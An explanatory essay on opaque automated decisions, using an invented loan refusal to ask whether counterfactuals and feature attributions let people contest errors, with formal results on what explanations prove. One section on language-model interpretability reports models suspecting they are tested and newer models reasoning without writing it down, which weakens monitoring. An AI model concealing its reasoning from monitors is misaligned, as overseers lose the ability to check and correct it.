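# Opaque automated decisions, and why an explanation may not be enough to contest them

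## What it takes to understand a decision and to contest one

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and welfare agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, while others apply patterns that a computer extracted from records of past cases. These patterns can be so intricate that nobody can say why one applicant passed and another failed. Opacity usually means that a given person cannot find out why a system produced a given outcome. It depends on the person, since an engineer may be able to trace a result that baffles both the clerk who passes it on and the applicant who receives it.

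Lawmakers and researchers have mostly answered opacity with explanations of how a system works or why it produced a particular outcome. This assumes that a person who understands a decision can challenge it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list grounds for contesting an adverse decision among the things an explanation should give people. But Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard explanation methods do not provide sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. Who is right depends largely on what a challenge involves, which is easiest to see by following a single decision from start to finish.

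### One decision, from data to appeal

In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan from a bank that uses a model built by a software company. The company is the developer. The bank is the operator, the organisation whose staff use the system to decide about others. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.46, which is below the bank's threshold of 0.50, so the bank refuses the loan. One of the model's inputs was her debt-to-income ratio, the share of her income that goes on debt payments. The ratio is 47% in the bank's records, but the true figure is 37%.

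The bank wants to know whether she will repay, but nobody can observe that on the day she applies. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe the process, a lender instead uses features, which are measured facts that correlate with repayment. The applicant types in some of them, such as her age and the amount she wants. The bank already holds others, like her transaction history, and collects more from public records and court judgments. Each source is prone to its own errors, such as an out-of-date employment status, a debt listed twice in a credit history, or a court judgment that belongs to someone else with the same name. Applicants usually know only what they typed, so the woman in the example has no particular reason to doubt the 47%.

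The features then go into a set of rules or a model. With fixed rules, people decide in advance what counts. A bank might refuse everyone whose ratio exceeds 45%, and programmers turn that rule into code. With a learned model, the developer gathers records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and a training program adjusts the numbers in a formula until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The formula may contain millions of such numbers, and nobody chose any of them for a reason that could go into a letter. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, also describes an intermediate form, in which software learns to copy people's informal judgements, such as the marks graders gave to essays.

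Under the 45% rule, the applicant could see what had happened in about a minute, since 47 is over the threshold and 37 is under it. Under the learned model, the same ten points may matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on what else is in her file. But fixed rules can also go wrong, because programmers can mistranslate a policy and a form has no place for facts that its designers did not foresee. The same chapter describes a care assessment in which the assessor answered a question about foot problems by saying the person had none, because the person was an amputee.

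The model's output is only a probability, and the bank turns it into a yes or a no by comparing it with the threshold. Where to put the threshold is the bank's own choice about how much risk to bear. If 0.46 is accurate, then of every hundred applicants with the same recorded features about forty-six would repay, and the bank refuses all of them. A refusal can therefore be a mistake in more than one sense. The person may be one of the forty-six. The estimate may be off for people with her features. Or, as here, the features may not be hers. (One can also quarrel with the threshold, but that is a quarrel with the bank's policy, and correcting a file will not settle it.)

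After a decision, the applicant receives a notice, which may give detailed reasons or none. If the applicant objects, some form of review follows. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, divide reviews into internal ones, by the body that made the decision, and external ones, by a separate body such as a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court.

### What an explanation tells its reader

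If the bank does give reasons, it could send a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the outcome to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Software generates the explanation by searching for a small change to the person's data that flips the decision while everything else stays constant. The method appeals to companies with trade secrets and to readers without statistical training, largely because the explanation does not need to describe the model's inner workings.

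The other common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the influence on the outcome. One widely used method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. For the applicant in the example, the weights might show that her debt-to-income ratio counted most towards refusal, while her length of employment counted in her favour.

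An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the outcome. Whether these methods produce faithful explanations has to be tested, but we can assume for now that they do. A faithful explanation of the refusal would cite a ratio of 47%, even though that figure comes from a false record. The correct figure, 37%, is in the applicant's own payslips and loan statements, not in the explanation, so she has to notice the mismatch herself. Whether she does may depend on which explanation she gets. "Had your ratio been 40%, we would have approved the loan" would reveal the error immediately, because her true ratio is already below 40%. "Had you asked for £2,000 less, we would have approved the loan" may be equally true of the model, but it would tell her nothing about her file.

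Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a very similar case, in which a bank has a mortgage applicant's ratio wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors, and that the bank would do better to show applicants their records and ask them to confirm the entries. This seems plainly right for a loan form with a dozen fields, but it is less obvious when an organisation holds a great deal of data about someone. Wachter and colleagues point out that a person might then have to check tens of thousands of items, and that a counterfactual at least narrows down which ones affected the decision. That helps only if the counterfactual includes the faulty entry.

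### Justifying a system, doing better next time, undoing a past decision

Huang and Grote separate three purposes for which people want explanations. The first is justification, which concerns whether an operator can defend using the system at all on the population it applies to. The evidence is mostly the model's track record, including how often it errs on test data, whether it performs similarly across demographic groups, and whether the thing it predicts is a fair stand-in for the thing that matters. Experts produce this evidence, and developers and operators are responsible for providing it. A bank could meet that responsibility completely and still be wrong about an individual applicant, because even a model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in twenty.

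Recourse, the second purpose, means steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, while the present one stands. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects several definitions, including the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. It proposes that a refused borrower needs to know why the lender refused and how to get the loan in future. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, hold that recourse is a problem of recommending rather than explaining. Their view has some merit, since a recommendation can be good advice and still leave open whether the refusal was sound.

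The advice assumes that the decision was correct. If the bank tells the applicant to bring her ratio down to 40%, it assumes that the record is right and her ratio is above 40%. It also assumes that the model's estimate and the threshold are right, because it tells her how to satisfy them. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) distinguishes two remedies. Someone who defaulted on several loans has to change her finances, while someone who repaid on time but whose file shows a default needs the file corrected. The paper calls the second remedy appeal. It also uses "recourse" to cover both remedies, but here the word means only the first. An applicant who mistakes the second situation for the first may spend a year paying down debts while the false entry stays in her file.

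The third purpose is contesting a past decision, which often requires different information. Methods for generating recourse advice leave out features that a person cannot change, because "be three years younger" is useless as advice. But the same statement might be the most valuable evidence of age discrimination that an employer could provide. Huang and Grote infer that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. They also note that recourse is cooperative, whereas a challenge is adversarial. A lender gives up little by telling people how to qualify, but a successful challenge may bring liability or a loss of trust, so an operator that can choose among many true explanations has a motive to choose an unhelpful one.

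Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a simple fix, a notice that covers both appeals and reapplications. It would describe the profile that would have succeeded, tell readers who believe they already fit it whom to contact for an appeal, and give everyone else a date by which to make the changes and reapply. This would work well for the applicant in the example if the profile mentioned her ratio. It would do less for someone whose record is accurate but who objects that the model misjudges people in her position.

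### What a successful challenge needs

Contestability has no agreed meaning. In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on an AI ethics framework that included contestability as a principle. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the submissions and found that some described it as an end in itself, close to a democratic right, and others as a tool for securing fairness or accountability. Huang and Grote use a narrow definition, in which a decision is contestable when the person has been given information good enough to support a demand to revoke it. They contrast this with a much broader definition from design research, in which contestability is part of a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers and ensures that people can intervene. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, also define it broadly, including challenges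 by the operator's staff and by third parties as well as methods such as audits. In medicine, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) places contestability in the workflow around a system, with a button for the pathologist to override a suggested grade, a way for the patient to request human re-review, and an audit trail.

Here contestability means a decision subject's practical ability to get a decision reviewed on its merits and reversed if it is wrong. Under the narrow definition, the bank would have done its part once the applicant had enough information to show the error, even if nobody there opened her letter. Huang and Grote are aware of this and treat legal and institutional arrangements as background conditions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but those conditions often determine whether a wrong decision is reviewed and reversed. The broad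 definitions include them, but also include so much else, from the design stage onwards, that it is hard to say whether a particular person can get a particular refusal reversed.

Huang and Grote distinguish the level of evidence needed to start a review (the triggering standard) from the higher level needed to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). The applicant's payslips and loan statements should meet the triggering standard, since they show that the bank scored her on a wrong figure. They do not show that the right figure would have changed the result. Finding out requires rerunning the model with 37% in place of 47% to see whether the output passes 0.50. A what-if query is a request to rerun the system on inputs that the decision subject chooses.

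The table lists what she needs in order to succeed, and how far an explanation could supply it.

| Requirement | In the invented loan case | Could an explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the decision | A letter stating that the bank refused and that a model scored her | Yes, if it arrives without her asking |
| A ground | "You have my debt-to-income ratio wrong" | Yes, if it states the recorded ratio or points to it |
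| Evidence | Payslips and loan statements, and a new run at 37% | In part: it can describe the model's behaviour, but the documents are hers |
| A route | A named office, a form, a deadline | No, though the same letter can print the details |
| A reviewer with power to reverse | Someone at the bank, or above it, who can correct the file and change the outcome | No |
| Time and help | Hours to assemble papers, perhaps an adviser | No, though a clear one saves some effort |

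Her ground for contesting the decision is among the simplest, because she knows her own debts. Other grounds depend on facts that only the operator or developer can produce. For example, an applicant might argue that other models, equally accurate overall, would have approved her. When equally accurate models give the same person different outcomes, this is known as predictive multiplicity, and neither a counterfactual nor a feature attribution for the bank's chosen model would reveal it.

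The lower rows of the table matter in practice. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about the moderation of their content. Some platforms offered no review, and many of the 230 people who did appeal ran into difficulties, such as missing instructions and appeals that nobody answered. A better explanation of the decision would not have helped someone whose appeal went unanswered. Content moderation is very different from lending, though, and the survey can't show how many of the appeals deserved to succeed.

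The reviewer's powers matter as much as the route to review. A reviewer who only reruns the same software on the same file will get 0.46 again. Wachter and colleagues observe that the value of an explanation depends on the kind of review that follows. An explanation has little practical effect if a person ignores the algorithm and decides the case afresh. It is more useful if the reviewer keeps the algorithm's assessment and considers objections to it, because the applicant can then point to the faulty input. However, National Australia Bank warned in its submission to the Australian consultation that human review can introduce bias and make results harder to reproduce.

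Time and help are the easiest requirements to overlook, perhaps because most discussions picture a healthy adult handling her own paperwork. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on a morphine drip whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment it has labelled "non-routine". The patient can concentrate for a few hours a day at most, and the bills may lead to bankruptcy. Even if the insurer explains its reasons clearly, the patient will probably need family or friends to bring the challenge.

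## Why builders and operators may be unable to account for one outcome

So far, the bank could say why it refused the loan if it was willing to. With a learned model, the bank may not know why, and the company that built the model may not know either.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or government. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between large learned models, which combine a great many numbers at once, and human reasoning, which follows a series of meaningful steps. Removing one source can leave the others in place. If a court orders a company to hand over its code, the claimant may still need an expert to read it, and the expert may be unable to say why a formula with a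 million fitted numbers gave the claimant a score of 0.46.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt this typology and ask which parts of it are peculiar to machine learning. They argue that secrecy is not. Consumers have never heard of many of the scores that describe them, often because the companies that compute the scores sell to other businesses. When people do know about a score, the company may still withhold the details. Trade-secret law protects only methods that a company takes care to keep secret, so a company that discloses its method may lose that protection. Companies also worry that applicants will manipulate their answers. But a lender that decides everything by hand can withhold details for the same reasons.

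Selbst and Barocas say much the same about expertise. A draft law in New York City focused on disclosing the source code behind city services, though the final bill only set up a task force. The code would have revealed little about a learned model anyway. It describes how training adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, and how to combine them with an applicant's data, but the parameters themselves determine who passes.

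On their account, machine learning is different partly because its models can be inscrutable, meaning that the rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their test is whether a person can simulate the model, that is, work out in their head what it would output for a given input. This is easiest when each extra £1,000 of income always adds the same amount to the score. It gets harder if the amount varies, harder again if extra income sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and harder still if the score jumps at unpredictable points. A graph could still show all this for one or two inputs, but nobody can draw one for forty.

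### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

A model can pass the simulation test and still be hard to make sense of. Suppose a lender discovers that people who type their names without capital letters repay less often, and deducts points for it. Any applicant could understand how that rule works, but hardly anyone could say why it should affect a loan decision. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive, because people can see the statistical relationship but lack a sensible explanation for it.

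To understand an inscrutable model, people need a usable description of its rules, whereas for a nonintuitive one they need an explanation of why the rules are what they are. That explanation has to come from how the model was developed, including the alternatives the developer considered and rejected. Selbst and Barocas also doubt that restricting models to genuine causes would help much, because the causes of human behaviour can be as complex and surprising as any correlation.

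The difference matters a good deal for contesting a decision. An applicant refused by an inscrutable model doesn't know what to argue against. An applicant who loses points over capital letters does know, but if she calls the rule absurd, the lender can reply that it predicts repayment. To rebut that, she would need evidence that it predicts badly, or badly for people like her, and the lender and the developer hold the repayment records.

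### How the reason for a refusal gets lost

Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together. If a particular parameter has the value 0.37, that is because the model's error was lower at that value, given the values of all the others. The developer chose what to predict, which records to use and which inputs to include, but those choices may not explain why one borrower was rejected.

Inputs can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a man applies to the same bank soon after moving house and changing jobs. The table gives the model's estimate of his chance of repaying, with everything else in his file held constant. The threshold is 0.50.

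| | Same job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | 0.60 (approve) | 0.56 (approve) |
| New address | 0.57 (approve) | 0.45 (refuse) |

A new address alone lowers the estimate by 0.03, and a new job alone lowers it by 0.04. If the effects only added up, he would score 0.53 and get the loan. But in the training data people with both changes defaulted unusually often, so the model subtracts another 0.08 when the two occur together. A clerk who checked each fact separately would find many approved applicants who had just moved and many who had just changed jobs, and might reasonably conclude that neither was the problem. There is also no single cause to name in the letter, because he would have got the loan if either change had not happened.

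A model with two inputs has only one pair to consider, but forty inputs make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a learned model can use any of them. Someone might be able to list every interaction that affected one applicant and still not help the reader understand the decision.

The outcome of a borderline case depends partly on something close to chance. The developer picks random starting values for the parameters, the order of the training records, a share of the records to hold back for testing, and when to stop training. If any of these had been different, the model might have been just as accurate overall but scored the woman from the first example at 0.51. This is one source of predictive multiplicity. Part of the true reason for her refusal may therefore be a random number that someone typed eighteen months earlier, and a bank is unlikely to mention that in a letter.

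Bought data can make a refusal harder to explain. The bank may buy raw facts, such as court judgments, or a finished score that another company's model produced. If it buys a score, it can trace its refusal only as far as the low score that company gave the applicant.

After the decision, the developer retrains the model on newer loans, and the supplier corrects or overwrites its records. If the bank kept neither the old model nor the applicant's file as it stood in February, a reviewer who reruns the case in June will get the new model's result for the updated file. That result may be useful to the applicant, but it doesn't show why the bank refused her.

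Finally, whoever sets the threshold may not understand the model. The bank's risk committee might, for example, raise it from 0.45 to 0.50 in January because funding has become more expensive. An applicant who scores 0.46 after the change would be refused a loan she would have got in December. The committee's decision explains her refusal as well as anything else does, but inspecting the model would not reveal it.

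### Who knows what

The knowledge needed to account for one outcome is therefore divided among several parties. The table shows a plausible division in the loan case. Real arrangements vary, and a bank that builds its own model would fill the roles in both of the first two rows.

| Party | The model and its training | The applicant's file | The threshold | Whether the entries are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
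| Developer | Knows the process, but not a reason for each parameter | Usually never sees it | Knows only a default, if it supplied one | No |
| Bank's risk staff | Know test results and the developer's documents | Can look it up | Know the figure and the reasons | No |
| Clerk who answers letters | No | Can look it up | May know the figure | Only if the applicant sends papers |
| Data supplier | No | Knows its own entries | No | Only as far as its sources are right |
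| Applicant | No | Knows what she typed | No | Yes, for most of them |

The person in the bottom row is best placed to spot the false debt-to-income ratio, but she may never see the entry. The developer, who is best placed to rerun the model, has no reason to suspect an error in the file, so each party can truthfully say that someone else has the answer.

Builders want to know whether a system works as intended and complies with equality law, while *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that the subject of a decision is more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" Documents written to address the builders' questions may be a poor guide to whether that person was treated fairly.

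Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, argues that decisions made in bulk depend on explanations passing between the people who set the goals, those who turn the goals into criteria, and those who apply the criteria to cases. A caseworker who sees a rule producing silly results can normally report that rule so the people above can amend it. With an inscrutable tool, the caseworker can report only that the result looks silly. The loss of reasons therefore affects both the person refused and the organisation, which loses one of its usual ways of noticing its own mistakes.

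### Old rules that nobody can explain

An automated system can be hard to account for even if it uses no machine learning. Imagine a benefits agency that hired a contractor in 1998 to turn 200 pages of policy into code. Programmers have patched the code after every change in the law since then, the contractor has closed, and the notes on the early patches are missing. A person wrote each rule for a reason, and a patient programmer could in principle recover all the rules, but the staff who answer the telephone know only what appears on their screens.

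Lost expertise constrains public systems. In April 2020, as unemployment claims surged, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a 1959 programming language that the state's ageing systems still used. Secrecy can also make a simple formula hard to account for. Several of the best-known legal disputes, including one over the scoring of teachers, concern calculations that experts could have checked if they had been allowed to see them.

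Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that software is always built for some purpose, and that people can always examine it through its design and goals and through its inputs and outputs. When a system looks like a black box to the people it affects, he argues, the cause is usually the power of those who run it. This is convincing for the benefits agency, which could have kept its notes, but less so for the man who moved house and changed jobs. Even if the bank kept and published perfect records of his case, there would be no short, true answer to his question. Still, Kroll is surely right that an operator chose to decide in this way and can be asked to defend that choice.

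### How far developers can read a large language model

The gap between having a model and understanding it is widest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An employer might use such a model to sort job applications. The developer has every parameter of these models and can record every intermediate number, but "nobody really knows how they work internally", according to the home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic, a leading AI company, publishes its research on the question.

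Large language models have billions of parameters, and even far smaller networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks that the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, has studied on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one on which it spent substantial effort has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers, and the researchers could not fully understand it.

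By the centre's severe standard, explaining a network means estimating how accurate it will be by reasoning from its structure, without just trying it on examples. Full understanding requires that almost nothing about its accuracy remain surprising. Nobody needs that much to account for one outcome. Anyone with a spreadsheet could follow a single list through the 432-parameter network in an afternoon and check every multiplication. They would then have a complete and faithful record of how the network reached its answer, but probably no better idea of why it gave that answer. They would still need a description short enough to reason with, and researchers have trouble finding one even for a network this small.

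Two of the largest research teams studying how AI models work have scaled back their ambition to explain them completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower problems on which it could measure progress. They did not rule out that the original goal might be achievable with more time and investment. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team had made a similar shift towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but was making better progress at translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these translations in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable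 enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translation methods. It starts from a snapshot of a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into text. A second copy receives only the text and tries to rebuild the list, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. The text must therefore carry information about the activity, but nothing in the training directly rewards it for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their case studies by other means.

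During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped explain why the model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the researchers traced the replies to malformed training data. The developers could therefore account for the strange outputs after the fact, but an operator without access to the model's internals and training data could hardly have done so. According to the same digest, the researchers also used the method to measure how often the model suspected that it was being tested, and found a noise level of 4% on ordinary conversations, which served as the control. Researchers can allow for noise like that when they compare thousands of conversations, but not when they examine one job applicant's case.

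Other tools have advanced too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, build on earlier OpenAI work that compared a model before and after harmful training and looked for the internal features whose activity had changed most. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents midway through its computation, but they ask readers to treat the result as something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. The company Goodfire is more optimistic about the field. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire found that most individual neurons in the models it studied have one identifiable job, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error measure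 by only 2.9%. It is unknown whether this holds for the leading companies' own models, whose designs are not public.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it seems to be becoming a less reliable way for an employer to learn why a model gave a particular answer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can work out more of a problem without writing it down, its written reasons can have less to do with its answer.

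Most credit models are much smaller than this. Selbst and Barocas note that these models generally use inputs that experts chose and named, such as length of employment, so people at least know what each input refers to.

### Are people any easier to account for?

A loan officer cannot trace the neural activity behind a refusal either. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of algorithms often apply a double standard, demanding transparency from machines that nobody expects of people. The reasons people give can also be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but when the researchers asked why, no one mentioned its position.

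The argument establishes that lacking an account of a system's inner workings is not enough reason to prefer a human decision-maker, and that a challenge can succeed without one, as appeals against officials routinely do. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accordingly concentrates on explanations that purport to justify a decision, and defends giving people an account they can understand even when it leaves out most of the computation. Machines also have an advantage over a human decision-maker such as a loan officer, because a reviewer can rerun a model with only one input changed, a thousand times if necessary.

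An official's reason can be more useful to the person refused than an explanation generated by software, because the official is committed to it. If an official writes "refused because your ratio exceeds 45%" and the true ratio is 37%, the stated reason is wrong, even if the official privately had others. When software generates the explanation, nobody is committed to it, so the bank can agree that the ratio was wrong and reply that the model also weighed thirty-nine other factors. Equal treatment would then mean requiring operators to adopt a reason as their own and reverse the decision if that reason proves wrong. This would be easier for engineers than fully explaining the model, but considerably more demanding for banks.

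The other objection is that much of this opacity is unnecessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the data are meaningful and well organised, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

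If that holds for lending, then the bank can't explain a refusal because of the model it chose to buy, and it is fair to ask the bank to show that a readable model did worse on its own data. Reinhart writes in *Interpretable and explainable models* that clear rules help the people subject to a decision, who can challenge a rule that is obviously wrong. Rudin's argument is weaker where the input is free text or images, which don't come as a short list of meaningful facts. A readable model also wouldn't stop an operator from keeping the rules secret, or explain why lower-case letters should be penalized.

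## What formal analysis says an explanation can prove

Suppose the bank keeps perfect records, understands its model and sends the refused applicant a faithful explanation. She now knows how the bank reached its decision, but to contest it she must also show that it was wrong. Defenders of explanation give different accounts of how the explanation helps her do that.

### From knowing why to showing a mistake

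Wachter and colleagues borrow counterfactual explanations from the theory of knowledge, where "if q were false, S would not believe p" describes what a person's belief depends on. Such a statement can be true even when the belief is foolish, as in their example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. In the same way, a counterfactual shows what a bank's estimate depends on, but not whether the estimate should depend on it.

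Wachter and colleagues expect counterfactuals to help people challenge decisions. For example, an applicant who learns that a low income led to her refusal can reply that the bank's figures are inaccurate or incomplete. Selbst and Barocas note that this is their only example, and that it concerns the data, not the model's inference from the data.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people rely on intuition to criticise the inference. They describe a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. It associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which looks wrong to anyone who knows a little about the two diseases. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because asthma patients came to hospital sooner and got faster and more intensive treatment. The researchers could recognise the problem because they could read the model's rule and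 check it against their medical knowledge.

Intuition helps much less with nonintuitive rules, such as the penalty for lower-case letters, and it also makes it too easy to come up with a plausible story. In another well-known case, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs' backgrounds. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

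In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues on moral grounds that people have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator.

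Vredenburgh thinks Behm would probably have done nothing with the same fact if his father had not been a lawyer, because a layperson can rarely tell that a criterion is objectionable without knowing why the employer considers it relevant. She therefore wants operators to state the rule they applied and their reasons for it, which is more than a counterfactual or a feature attribution contains. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract from automated systems the kind of explanation that arguments like hers require. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, hold that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

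### Four ways for a model to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what logically follows about a decision if the explanation is faithful and the reader's intuition is correct. Their framework separates the true state, whether the applicant will repay, from two probabilities. The first, *p*(*x*), is the share of people with features *x* who repay, and the second, *m*(*x*), is the model's estimate of that share. The threshold τ is 0.50 at the bank.

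A perfect lender would approve exactly those who will repay. The bank's own standard is to approve people whose *p*(*x*) is above τ. But the bank doesn't know *p*, so it compares *m* with τ, using the features it has on file, whether or not they are true. A decision can therefore go wrong at several levels, which the table lists from the weakest complaint to the strongest.

| Level | What is wrong | In the loan case |
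|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccurate | *m* differs from *p* for some features close to hers | The model puts a similar person at 0.60 when 0.58 is right |
| Somewhere contestable | The decision is wrong for some features close to hers | A similar person gets a loan that the bank's own standard would deny |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision about her is not the one her true features warrant | Her features warrant 0.55, and the bank refused |
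| Normatively contestable | The decision about her does not match the true state | She would have repaid |

If the bank's records are accurate, a complaint in the third row implies the two above it, because the features counted as close to hers include her own. The reverse does not hold. The last row differs somewhat, because even with a correct estimate of 0.46, the bank refuses some people who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, because most models are wrong somewhere, only the last two rows give a bank reason to reverse its decision.

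### What counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors establish

Freiesleben and colleagues pair each of three explanation methods with a rule of thumb that an ordinary person might bring to it. Counterfactuals go with continuity, the rule that people with very similar features should get the same decision. In a standard dataset of 1,000 German loans, they found an applicant whom their model refused when the requested amount was 1,344 and would have approved at 1,382. If continuity holds for this pair, the correct decision is the same at both amounts. The model gave two different decisions, so one of them is wrong. This is Theorem 1, and it leaves open which one. (The model was a poor one. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, when approving everybody would have scored 70%, so the example shows what a conflict looks like and not how often good models produce one.)

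To prove that the mistake can be entirely in the neighbour's decision, Freiesleben and colleagues construct a lender that uses a single feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment is *x* itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender should approve people in the upper half. Its model estimates 2*x* for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest. These estimates peak in the middle, so the lender approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Two people count as close if their values of *x* differ by less than 0.1. The table shows a few cases.

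| *x* | Warranted probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | refuse | approve |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | approve | approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | approve | approve |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | approve | approve |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | approve | refuse |

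An applicant at 0.20 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it at 0.26. The two points are close enough to deserve the same decision, so she can correctly infer that the model made a mistake. The mistake is the approval at 0.26, and her refusal is correct. An applicant at 0.80 has the same estimate, 0.40, and also has an approved neighbour 0.06 away, at 0.74, but her refusal is wrong. Neither woman can tell from continuity alone whether the mistake is her refusal or the neighbour's approval. The woman at 0.80 has a further clue, because a lower *x* would have helped her, but that could equally mean that the lender should have refused the neighbour.

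LIME is paired with a rule about direction, for example that asking for a larger loan should never improve an applicant's chances. LIME samples altered records and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for them. For the German applicant, it gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614, so asking for more improved the applicant's chances in the fitted sum.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which such a clash proves an error. Suppose the true chance never falls as feature *k* rises, yet LIME gives that feature a negative weight. If LIME's average squared error is smaller than the variance of *w*ₖ*z*ₖ (the spread that this feature alone contributes to the weighted sum), the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby. If the model were right everywhere nearby, its output would never fall as *k* rose. The closest such an output can come to a falling line is a flat line through the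 middle, which gives an average squared error equal to that variance. LIME's error can be smaller only if the model's output falls somewhere that the true chance does not. The proof also requires LIME to sample the features independently of each other.

The constructed lender shows how little this may matter. Around *x* = 0.60, LIME finds a slope of −2 and fits the model perfectly, so its error is zero. If it samples evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the model's estimates have a variance of 4 × 0.2² ÷ 12, or about 0.013, and the condition holds easily. The estimate of 0.80 is indeed wrong, since the correct figure is 0.60. But both numbers are above 0.5, as they are for everyone else with *x* between 0.5 and 0.7, so every decision in the neighbourhood is correct. LIME has therefore established only the weakest complaint. To prove even that, the applicant would need LIME's error figure as well as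 its weights. Whether LIME fits real models this well would have to be tested.

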